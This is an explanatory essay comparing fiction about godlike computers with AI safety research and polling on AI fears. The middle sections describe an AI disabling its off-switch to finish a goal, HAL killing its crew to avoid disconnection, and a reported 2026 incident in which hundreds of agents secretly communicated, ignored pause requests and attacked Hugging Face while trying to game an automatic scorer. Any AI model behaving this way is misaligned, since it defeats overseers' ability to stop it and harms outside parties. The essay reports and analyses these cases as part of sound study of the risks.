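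If you are playing against an exact copy of yourself, the copy will do whatever you do, so you should cooperate and take the $10, even though your choice doesn't cause the copy's. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had proposed a theory that takes this kind of link into account. Roko pointed out that such a link could also exist between people now and a future machine. If you understood the machine's program well enough to know that it would punish you, its policy could affect you before anyone had built it.

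The main problem with the basilisk is that it has no reason to carry out its threat. It can't punish anybody until it has been built, and torturing those who didn't help would then use up resources without making it exist any sooner. Colossus carries out its threats because it has more demands to make of the people watching, whereas the basilisk's only demand is to be built, which has already happened by then.

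Theories like Yudkowsky's weaken this objection, since a machine that follows one might keep to a policy even after it has had its intended effect. But then the victim has to know the machine's reasoning in detail and be sure that it isn't bluffing. A bluff would frighten people just as much without the machine having to carry out the threat. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried. He added that the sensible policy is to ignore such threats, which removes any reason to make them.

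Singler's *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* sets the argument beside Pascal's wager and reads it as implicit religion, a commitment that takes a religious form outside any religion. Pascal argued that people should live as if God existed, because the possible reward is infinite and the cost is small. Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that some other god may want the opposite. Suppose that a machine that punishes people for not helping has a probability *p*, that a machine that punishes people for helping has a probability *q*, that either punishment would be as bad as *D*, and that helping costs *c*. Then it pays to help only if

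(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *c*.

This doesn't help anyone who can't tell whether *p* is larger than *q*, however large *D* is. Ziz LaSota, who was at the center of a small group on the edge of the LessWrong community, wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of hostile AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. This threat is nearly the reverse of Roko's, and it frightened her just as much.

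According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko meant all this as a reason not to build such a machine, and other users broadly rejected it. But he also mentioned someone who had terrible nightmares about it. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, in case somebody found a version that worked. The ban made the idea famous, and outsiders assumed the forum believed it.

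A 2016 survey of the wider community suggests that few people accepted Roko's argument or worried about the basilisk. Of the 1,469 people who gave an opinion, 75 (about 5%) said the argument was correct, though eight of them also said they didn't know what it was. When asked whether they were currently worrying about the basilisk, 29 of about 1,600 people said yes, and another 60 said yes, but only because they worried about everything.

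### Asking the oracle

Chatbots have made it much easier to treat a machine as an oracle because they reply. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Chereș, Groza and colleagues use the word "GPTheology" for seeing ChatGPT and similar systems as divine or nearly so. They collected 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, five about technology or philosophy and one about Christianity. They used a language model to extract 7,857 short statements from these texts, grouped similar statements with software, and then looked for religious themes.

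Some people expect AI to abolish death or work, some suspect that it is the Antichrist, and some consult it for wisdom. Some have used chatbots to imitate dead relatives and described the experience as a blessing. One user was always polite to the chatbot so that it would spare him in the revolution, which is a mild version of Roko's basilisk.

We can't tell from the study how common any of this is. Chereș and colleagues searched for phrases such as "worship AI" and "pray to AI", so they were likely to find religious texts. Their searches for prayer and ritual also included "I talk to ChatGPT every day" and "I ask AI for life advice", which aren't specifically religious. They compare a prompt to a prayer, but most people who type a question into a chatbot are asking for information, as they would at a library desk. They also concede that users often talk this way half in jest.

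Some religious institutions have used AI themselves. Chereș and colleagues mention a temple in Malaysia that introduced an AI version of the sea goddess Mazu in 2025, and a Swiss church that offered advice from an AI Jesus in 2024. Visitors to the temple were presumably devoted to Mazu before the AI version existed. In both cases the computer does the job of a statue or a priest, and nobody has to believe that it is a god.

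Dependence is a more likely problem. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), which examines what people say online about confiding in chatbots, quotes someone who turns to one for religious guidance when prayers seem to go unanswered. The person says "it actually helps, which worries me". Others warned that a chatbot may repeat a user's beliefs back to them, as Mrs. Davis does on purpose. These are individual posts and don't show how many people feel the same.

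Designers can try to avoid this kind of reliance. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) describes a system that asks people questions about their prayers instead of writing the prayers for them. One man who kept a diary for the study had preferred a Bible app that worked this way over ChatGPT. Another design reads a user's prayer journal and shows related prayers. The designers deliberately kept users from choosing which prayers appear or finding out why, so that each one would seem to turn up by chance.

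## Loss of control in the stories and in AI safety research

A Lyft driver who tires of the algorithm can delete the app and look for other work. AI safety researchers worry about *loss of control*, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system, or a set of them, that affects them. Most stories about machine gods reach that state in much the same way, and their picture comes down to five claims:

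1. There is one machine.
2. It awakens at a particular moment.
3. It acts from malice, pride or love.
4. It is superior to people in everything at once.
5. After that moment nothing can be done.

Brown's "Answer" suggests all five, including the fused switch, in 250 words. Other stories have only some of them. AM becomes conscious and hates people but can't raise the dead, and Forster's Machine never becomes conscious.

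### Good's intelligence explosion

The most influential argument that something like this could happen comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes. Good (1965) favoured building an ultraintelligent machine, and he opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building one soon.

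Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is easily dropped when the passage is quoted, as in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, which ends the sentence just before it. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints the whole passage.

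Good starts with a machine that beats everyone at everything, which may never be built, but his argument needs only a machine that is very good at designing computers and programs. Today's version of the argument starts with this narrower machine. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, ask what would follow if AI systems took over the research that produces AI systems. They think such systems could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before they are superhuman in general. Current abilities are uneven. Anthropic, an AI company, reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

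Good's next premise, that designing machines is an intellectual activity, is only partly true. Researchers also need data and computing power for experiments, and training a large model can take three months or more, however intelligent the researchers are. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes a different objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who thinks the argument confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. A great violinist, for example, may be a poor teacher and not know how to build a better violinist. This is a good objection to the idea that a chess program could take over the world, but it is weaker when the machine is good at AI research.

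The step from one better machine to an explosion is the most doubtful. It requires each generation to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives an example in which every gain is half the size of the one before. If the first generation adds half of the original machine's intelligence, the total after endless improvement is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2,

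so the machine gets better for ever and never becomes more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends Good's argument, assumes that this won't happen, because greater intelligence will bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the argument's defenders have not given enough support for assumptions of this kind.

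Whether the gains shrink is partly a question of fact. As AI systems take over research, the research workforce grows, but improvements become harder to find. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a number, which is above 1 if the growth in the workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty. Estimates from past progress in three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the number stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

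Many things might prevent an intelligence explosion, especially limits on computing power. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and they don't think AI has yet sped up research enough to set off an explosion. It would also be hard to tell when AI had done so. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, accepts that some version of the loop is already running but points out that there is no agreed way to measure it.

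The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what the most extreme kind of explosion would require. Many models use an equation of the form

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*,

where *A* is the system's capability, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. If *p* is 1, capability grows like money at compound interest. If *p* is even slightly more than 1, the curve turns vertical on a definite date and capability becomes infinite. Ord isn't sure that anybody in the field expects this to happen, and he shows that the result depends on the form of the equation. If the rate of growth is proportional to *A* × log *A* instead, capability eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is still finite on any date you choose.

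According to Ord, the curve can turn vertical only if the time needed to produce each new generation shrinks towards zero. Suppose instead that each generation always takes three months and is twice as capable as the last. After two years, the eighth generation would be 2^8 = 256 times as capable as the original machine. This would be alarming, but people would have had eight chances to examine what they had made and decide whether to continue.

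Good's argument therefore gives some support to how quickly computers gain power in the stories, but very little to the scenes in which they become conscious. A machine could design its successor without being conscious, and if its rise took two years, people might not be able to identify a single moment when it happened.

### One machine or several

Nick Bostrom calls a single agent in charge of the world, with no effective rival, a *singleton*. It could be a machine or a world government able to put down any challenge. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, describes how he thinks a machine might become a singleton. If machine intelligence is easy to improve, a system that starts improving itself undergoes an intelligence explosion. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can prevent it from taking over, and it then determines the fate of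 humanity.

A small lead can become a large one when research speeds up. If two companies are six months apart when the leader's research becomes ten times as fast, the leader will make five years' worth of progress at the old rate before the second company reaches the same point. The second company's research then speeds up too, but that may be too late to matter.

Thorstad's doubts about growth also apply here. According to a *Summary* of his paper, Bostrom supposes that intelligence rapidly becomes easier to improve, whereas fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing returns in intelligence. Rivals might also copy the leader's discoveries or steal its model. Chan and colleagues think the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

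Good had also arrived at the idea of a single machine, but by different reasoning. In his short essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected intelligent machines to communicate so well that it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought, the machines could meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to join together. Jones used almost the same plot in *Colossus* four years later. Good was hopeful about the prospect and saw it as a possible route to world government. He wanted a single oracle controlled by the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

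He was right that it can be hard to say how many machines there are. A company can run one AI model as thousands of separate agents, each with its own task, and whether they behave as one machine depends on how well they work together. The stories rarely include a machine that is one in some respects and many in others. More often, two computers merge completely, as Wintermute and its twin do.

### A machine that would rather stay on

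Few researchers take seriously the idea that a machine will turn against people because it hates them. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a review of the debate written for policymakers, concludes that nearly all serious accounts trace the danger to indifference. The Singularity Institute, an early AI safety group, likewise dismissed robots that resent their low status as "the stuff of science fiction". An indifferent machine might still harm people by using the scarce resources they need to live for other purposes.

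An indifferent AI can still have a reason to resist being switched off. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-preservation may be a basic drive in AI systems, because staying in operation, like having money or computing power, is useful for nearly any purpose.

Suppose a machine has a year to prove a theorem, and a 95% chance of success if it runs for the whole year. If there is a 10% chance that its owners will switch it off early, its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. It could raise this to 95% by disabling the switch, and it might do better still by taking over other people's computers. It does not have to fear death or dislike its owners to have a reason to do these things. The arithmetic would be the same if the job were to plant trees or cure a disease.

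The argument has exceptions. Multivac in *All the Troubles of the World* wants to die, and a machine whose task takes a second gains nothing from another year of operation. Designers could also give the machine a penalty for touching its switch, although a clever machine might then persuade its owners to leave the switch alone, which is another case of Wiener's problem with wishes. More fundamentally, the argument applies only to systems that plan and pursue a goal over time. People have to test today's systems to find out how far they do this.

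The stories get the behaviour right but usually give the wrong reason for it. Brown's machine guards its switch because it is a god, but a machine with a theorem to prove might do the same because it couldn't finish the proof if it were turned off.

### The computer that Bowman disconnects

HAL 9000, in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is much closer to the researchers' version. Good was an adviser on the film. HAL runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter and reports that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The two astronauts who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, find nothing wrong with the part. They shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them and agree that they may have to disconnect HAL, but it reads their lips through the window.

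HAL kills Poole, who is working outside the ship. When Bowman goes out to recover the body, HAL turns off the life support of three hibernating crew members and refuses to let Bowman back in, explaining, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." Disconnection would interfere with HAL's goal, so it acts against the people who could disconnect it. Later, as Bowman removes its memory, HAL tells him that it is afraid. The film doesn't settle whether this is true or a last attempt to stop him.

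Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock, without a helmet, and disconnects HAL's higher functions by hand. He can do this because HAL's mind is in a room on the ship that he can enter. HAL has no backup copy, can act only through the ship's equipment, and doesn't expect Bowman to cross a vacuum holding his breath. Bowman can also survive without HAL, because the ship keeps flying and he still has air. Heinlein's economic computer was just as easy to attack, but people couldn't do without it.

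HAL kills four of the five people on board, so a machine can do terrible harm even if people later regain control of it. But the film also shows that something can still be done after a machine turns against people. Chalmers takes a similar view of the intelligence explosion as a whole. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) reports that his list of possible obstacles includes active prevention and "disinclination", the possibility that people or machines able to start an explosion might choose not to. It agrees with Chalmers that disinclination is the most likely obstacle, though not a very likely one.

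### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improved slowly and no machine ever tried to seize power. Nobody could shut down an economy the way Bowman shuts down HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, by climbing inside and removing its memory.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. People in rich countries can buy one whenever they like because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work to supply it, and because customers have money, which most of them earn by working. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need people too, as taxpayers. The researchers conclude that economies and states serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what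 to buy, and because neither can run without people.

AI could remove the need for people, and each step towards this might look sensible. A firm that has a person check every decision loses business to a firm that doesn't. Young people stop training for jobs that they expect to disappear, which gives employers another reason to use machines. Companies that grow rich this way spend some of the money influencing laws and public opinion. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters.

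In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable and may get richer, but they have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Measured economic growth might be high in both cases.

No system in this account needs to be misaligned, in the sense of pursuing something its users don't intend. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think making individual systems obedient won't be enough, and they say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI risks by type, describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent behind it and no single defining event.

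Of the stories, Forster's "The Machine Stops" comes closest to the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, because its people lose control by giving up one skill after another. But Forster's disaster comes when the Machine breaks down, while in their scenario everything keeps working, but for somebody else's benefit. A loss of control like that would be difficult to film, which may be one reason writers prefer sudden, dramatic takeovers.

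One objection is that people would still own the companies and could vote to share the proceeds. Oil-producing countries offer a partial comparison, because oil brings in a lot of money with little labour. Norway shares that money widely, while some other governments use it to rule without their citizens' consent. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so good institutions may survive if they are in place early. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms still needed people for a fair part of the work, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

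The figures that Kulveit and colleagues give show little evidence of the process. They report that labour's share of American GDP has been remarkably stable for over a century, and a long fall in that share would be one of the first signs.

### Seven hundred agents in July 2026

The best-documented case of AI agents acting outside their makers' control took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could solve computer security problems. It ran the models as agents that were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

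These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote for the research organisation METR. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the new figure with the earlier belief that only "one or two agents" were responsible.

The agents were trying to get a passing grade, not to rule anybody, and many of them had been given problems that were impossible to solve. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's data. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents wrongly assumed that it would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none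 of this improved their scores.

Some agents went beyond their own tasks to look for access and information that might help the group. This behavior fits the argument that resources help with almost any goal, and it doesn't require malice. Self-preservation explains the behavior less well, since some agents risked failing their own tasks to find something out for the others.

The agents cooperated only partly. One did much of the organising and handed out about a tenth of the assignments while it was active, but others ignored requests to pause and got in one another's way. OpenAI calls the swarm "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Jones was right to worry about what happens when computers that are meant to be separate start communicating, but he made working together look easier than it was for these agents.

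Agents had begun leaving notes for one another during training in May, rather than suddenly awakening in July. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity late in May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant. On 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, an alert led OpenAI to investigate. The company stopped the test runs and locked away the model that was mainly responsible.

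OpenAI could have done this at any time if it had known what was happening. Colossus announces its demands and Brown's machine introduces itself as God, so the people in those stories know they have a problem. The agents announced nothing to the people in charge. This is a serious gap in the stories, because people won't use an off switch if they don't know they need to.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, found the incident much more frightening than this account of a cheating scandal may suggest. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had read far more of the evidence than most people, but it is hard to say what being halfway to a takeover means. The agents showed that they could organise and get past barriers, but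 their aim stayed very small, and more capable agents with a larger aim would be more dangerous.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to the week of the attack and let them into its offices for only a few days. They had so much material that they used AI models to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the attack, and they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. Members of Congress have since proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would set up independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

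The table puts each of the stories' claims beside the research argument closest to it and the evidence up to early October 2026.

| The story's claim | The research argument | The evidence to date |
|---|---|---|
| There is one machine | Bostrom: one agent might gain a lead that no rival can close. Kulveit and colleagues: control could drain away through many separate systems | About 1,200 agents communicated in July 2026 and cooperated imperfectly |
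| It awakens at a moment | Good: machines that design better machines could cause a rapid rise in capability, with no need for consciousness | AI now does much of the work of AI research, but Chan and colleagues think an explosion has not begun |
| It acts from malice, pride or love | Almost any lasting goal gives a system reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources | The July agents sought access to other systems in order to pass a test |
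| It is superior in everything at once | Great skill at AI research alone might be enough | Systems write most of the code at Anthropic, while GPT-6 still fails some tasks that experienced researchers can do |
| After that moment nothing can be done | It depends on how soon people notice, how large the machine's lead is and whether they can manage without it | OpenAI stopped its agents, but only eight days after the attack began |

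## Whether the stories show what the public fears

The stories are an unreliable guide to how people might lose control of AI, but they could still be a good guide to what people fear. If millions of people pay to watch a computer take over the world, it seems reasonable to conclude that many of them worry about that happening.

The stories show what the public fears about AI only if three assumptions hold. Writers have to share the public's fears, since otherwise a story expresses only its author's. Audiences have to choose stories that match their own fears. And the fear has to be about AI rather than something else the computer stands for.

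### Why people write and watch these stories

Some of the best-known writers weren't afraid of computers. Asimov wrote about ruling computers for decades and usually sided with them. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which summarises four workshops with more than 150 experts, reports that he disparagingly called the idea that our creations will rise up against us the "Frankenstein complex". I. J. Good, the adviser on *2001*, was hopeful about such machines too. The curator Patrick Gyger, quoted in *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023), seems about right when he says that science fiction "sometimes" expresses hopes and fears for the future.

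It is harder to tell what audiences fear than what writers fear. Millions of people enjoy murder mysteries without expecting to be murdered, and many people who saw the last two *Mission: Impossible* films went to watch Tom Cruise's stunts. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If about four in five people have seen at least one of these films, the audience includes many people who aren't worried about AI.

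Audiences can also choose only from what studios offer. The Royal Society quotes the director Lana Wachowski, who complains that "movies are green-lit based on past movies". Six *Terminator* films had come out by 2019, but the sixth is better evidence that the earlier ones made money than that fear of AI had grown.

### Four hopes and four fears

The best-known attempt to sort what people imagine about AI is Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and grouped what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

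- AI might let people live much longer (*immortality*), but they might lose their identity and become more machine than human (*inhumanity*).
- It might free people from work (*ease*), but also make them redundant (*obsolescence*).
- It might fulfil people's desires (*gratification*), but they might then stop needing one another (*alienation*).
- It might give people power over others (*dominance*), but it might turn against them (*uprising*).

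Cave and Dihal connect each hope about AI to a matching fear through control. A machine that does all the work benefits people who can direct it and decide how to share what it produces. If they lose that control, the same machine leaves them without jobs or a say in how it is used. The hope and the fear involve the same technology, so a writer who describes one has already described most of the other.

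The machine god belongs with dominance and uprising. *Colossus*, in which a government loses control of its own weapon, is the clearest case.

Other stories about machine gods start from a different hope. Forster's Machine and Williamson's humanoids offer ease, Samantha in *Her* offers gratification, and Prime Intellect offers immortality. These machines also end up beyond anyone's control, although "uprising" doesn't quite describe machines like the humanoids, which only follow their instructions.

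A survey of 300 works can show which ideas writers and commentators keep returning to, but researchers would have to ask members of the public to find out whether they share those ideas.

### What the British public said in 2019

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people online about AI and weighted the answers to represent the population of the United Kingdom. The survey took place more than three years before most people had used a chatbot, so the results show what people thought about AI when they knew it mainly by reputation.

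The 85% who had heard of AI read eight short statements in random order, one for each hope and fear. For each statement, they said whether they had come across the idea before, how they felt about it on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely they thought it was to come true. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

| Idea | What the statement suggested | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
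|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | People rely too much on machines, which replace them at work and socially | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Alienation | People prefer AI company to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Inhumanity | Enhanced bodies become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen the country's military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
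| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Immortality | Medicine advances so far that people live for ever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Ease | Computers do more everyday tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |

Only ease and immortality made more people excited than concerned. Cave and colleagues wrote the statement about a perfect friend as a hope, but nearly three times as many people found it concerning as exciting. They also counted better weapons for one's own country as a hope, but twice as many people were concerned as excited.

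The idea in the survey closest to a machine god was that computers might become more powerful than people. Nearly half of the respondents had heard this idea, nearly half were concerned about it, and almost twice as many thought it likely as thought it unlikely. But it ranked third for concern, behind two fears about ordinary life.

The wording of the statements makes the comparison less exact than the percentages suggest. The statement about uprising was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention a revolt, so somebody thinking of a chess program could agree with it. The statement about obsolescence covered jobs, relationships and socialising, so it overlapped with alienation, which Cave and colleagues admit was an oversight. The answers don't show how many of the 51% were worried about losing their jobs.

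A larger problem is that the eight ideas came from Cave and Dihal's study of what people had already written about AI. If people had a fear that writers had ignored, this part of the survey couldn't have found it.

Before they saw any of the statements, respondents could describe AI in their own words, as they would to a friend, and 622 did. A quarter mentioned robots, and films may well be part of the reason. About 8% expressed anxiety instead of giving a definition, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction.

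Six of the 14 named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, which is about a robot boy who wants his mother to love him. They had just been asked to describe AI, so the film's title probably helped bring it to mind. Two named *The Terminator* and nobody named HAL. Cave and colleagues rightly say that 14 answers are too few to draw conclusions from, and a person can take an idea from a film without mentioning it. Still, if stories about godlike computers had dominated what people thought about AI, more of them would probably have come up.

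### What people fear in 2025 and 2026

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the results.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37% | 18% |
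| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came in less than eight months, between December 2022 and August 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Film-makers had been warning people about computers for more than fifty years, so it is hard to see how their stories could have caused such a sudden change, or how anyone could have predicted it from them. The first film about the Entity did open less than three weeks before the August survey, but one film seems unlikely to account for a rise of fourteen points.

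Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so it doesn't measure fear of a machine god. Pollsters have recently asked more directly about control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten American adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers.

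People can call everything on such a list important, and most of them also gave high ratings to the environment and the economy. "Human control" is also vague. It could mean being able to switch off a superintelligence, or having a bank clerk who can change a decision about a loan. Pew Research Center (2025) found that most Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

Some polls show more clearly that the public fears AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September poll of 2,051 American adults, found that most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

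Both polls also found that people worry more about humans using AI to hurt other humans. This makes it harder to infer public opinion from the stories, where the machine's first victims are usually the people who build and own it.

Both polls came after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and by the time of the Associated Press survey even the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In 2019 a person who worried that computers would get out of hand had little to go on besides stories and speculation, but by September 2026 they could have got the idea from the news. High levels of concern today are therefore weaker evidence that the stories expressed a fear people already had.

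The most consistent worry is about jobs. Pew found in June 2026 that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Researchers at King's College London found that seven in ten people in Britain worry about the economic effects of AI taking jobs, and one in five think mass unemployment could lead to civil unrest (Euronews, 2026). *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that most people worry more about concrete problems such as job losses than about human extinction. The Quinnipiac result doesn't contradict this, because people can be concerned about extinction when a pollster raises it and still think more often about their wages.

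Surveys also find concern about privacy and misinformation, but these polls don't show whether people fear them more than loss of control. Kelley and colleagues found concern about privacy and jobs in a 2019 survey of eight countries. They also cite an American survey from the same year in which people feared that faked videos would destroy trust in information. The stories now include that fear, since the Entity can fake anything digital, but most of the older machine gods didn't need to lie.

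People have also been able to form opinions of AI by using it. In a separate report, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults now use chatbots, and roughly a quarter of all adults use them every day. It also found that more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well.

### Films need something to go wrong

The Royal Society points out that storytelling favours conflict, which makes disasters much easier to write than utopias. A story in which a computer works perfectly and everyone is happy would be dull, so there would be plenty of films about murderous computers even if nobody feared AI.

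Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that a country where most people fear AI has a 95% chance of producing a hit film about a murderous computer in any decade, and a country where few people fear it has an 80% chance. If you think at first that a country is equally likely to be of either kind, and then learn that it has produced such a hit, the chance that most of its people fear AI is

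0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

You started at 50%, so the film has told you very little.

The need for conflict explains why something goes wrong in a story, but not what goes wrong. In films about submarines, the trouble comes from leaks, mutinies and enemy ships, and the submarine is rarely the villain. A film about AI could similarly be about thieves who steal it or a company that goes bankrupt building it. But the Royal Society describes an analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring theme in films about AI. Writers evidently expect audiences to find a loss of control believable.

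This is a fair reply, but a computer is also a convenient villain. It can talk, writers don't have to invent a past to explain its behaviour, and no country's censors will object to how a film portrays it.

### The Terminator and the robot cat

Most of the stories discussed so far are by British or American men, which the Royal Society suggests may have affected what the stories are about. People have often justified ruling others by claiming to be more intelligent, especially in colonial empires. The fear that a cleverer machine will rule us may reflect that history, and if so, it comes most naturally to people whose own group has done the ruling.

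The British survey slightly supports the idea that the audience is also narrow. About 48% of men had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, compared with 39% of women. People with more education and income were also more likely to have heard this.

Worry about AI now extends well beyond the traditional readers of science fiction. In the Associated Press survey, most Democrats and most Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. The fear may have started in a small group's stories and become common, or the wider public may have arrived at it separately.

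Stories about intelligent machines differ between countries. According to the Royal Society, the usual picture of one in Britain is the Terminator, while in Japan it is Doraemon, "a podgy, friendly, blue robot cat". Japan also had Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, the friendly hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison of 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The Chinese papers more often presented the program as no threat. *Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Cave and Dihal, collects essays on how people around the world picture intelligent machines.

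If stories reflect public fears, people in countries with friendlier stories should be less afraid, and to some extent they are. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research, finds that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that people in many of the 24 other countries Pew has studied are less concerned than Americans.

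The stories match public fears only loosely. Osamu Tezuka, who created Mighty Atom, also wrote a 1960s volume of his comic *Phoenix* in which computers rule the last cities on Earth and start a nuclear war. Indians remained optimistic about AI after *Enthiran*, one of the country's biggest hits of 2010, in which a robot turns on its inventor and builds an army of copies of itself.

National income may explain the pattern better than stories do. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people and found that those in Brazil, India and Nigeria were more often excited about AI, while those in richer countries such as Australia, Canada and the United States more often found it worrying or futuristic. South Koreans stressed its usefulness. Kelley and colleagues warn that their samples in the poorer countries overrepresented city dwellers, and that people on Indian survey panels tend to give answers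 they think will please. Another study that Brauner and colleagues (2025) cite found that attitudes to AI depend more on individual differences than on culture.

A Hollywood film can't show what people in Lagos or Osaka think about AI. It is a better guide to what Americans think, though still an incomplete one, because its writers and American viewers have seen the same news.

### What else the machine might stand for

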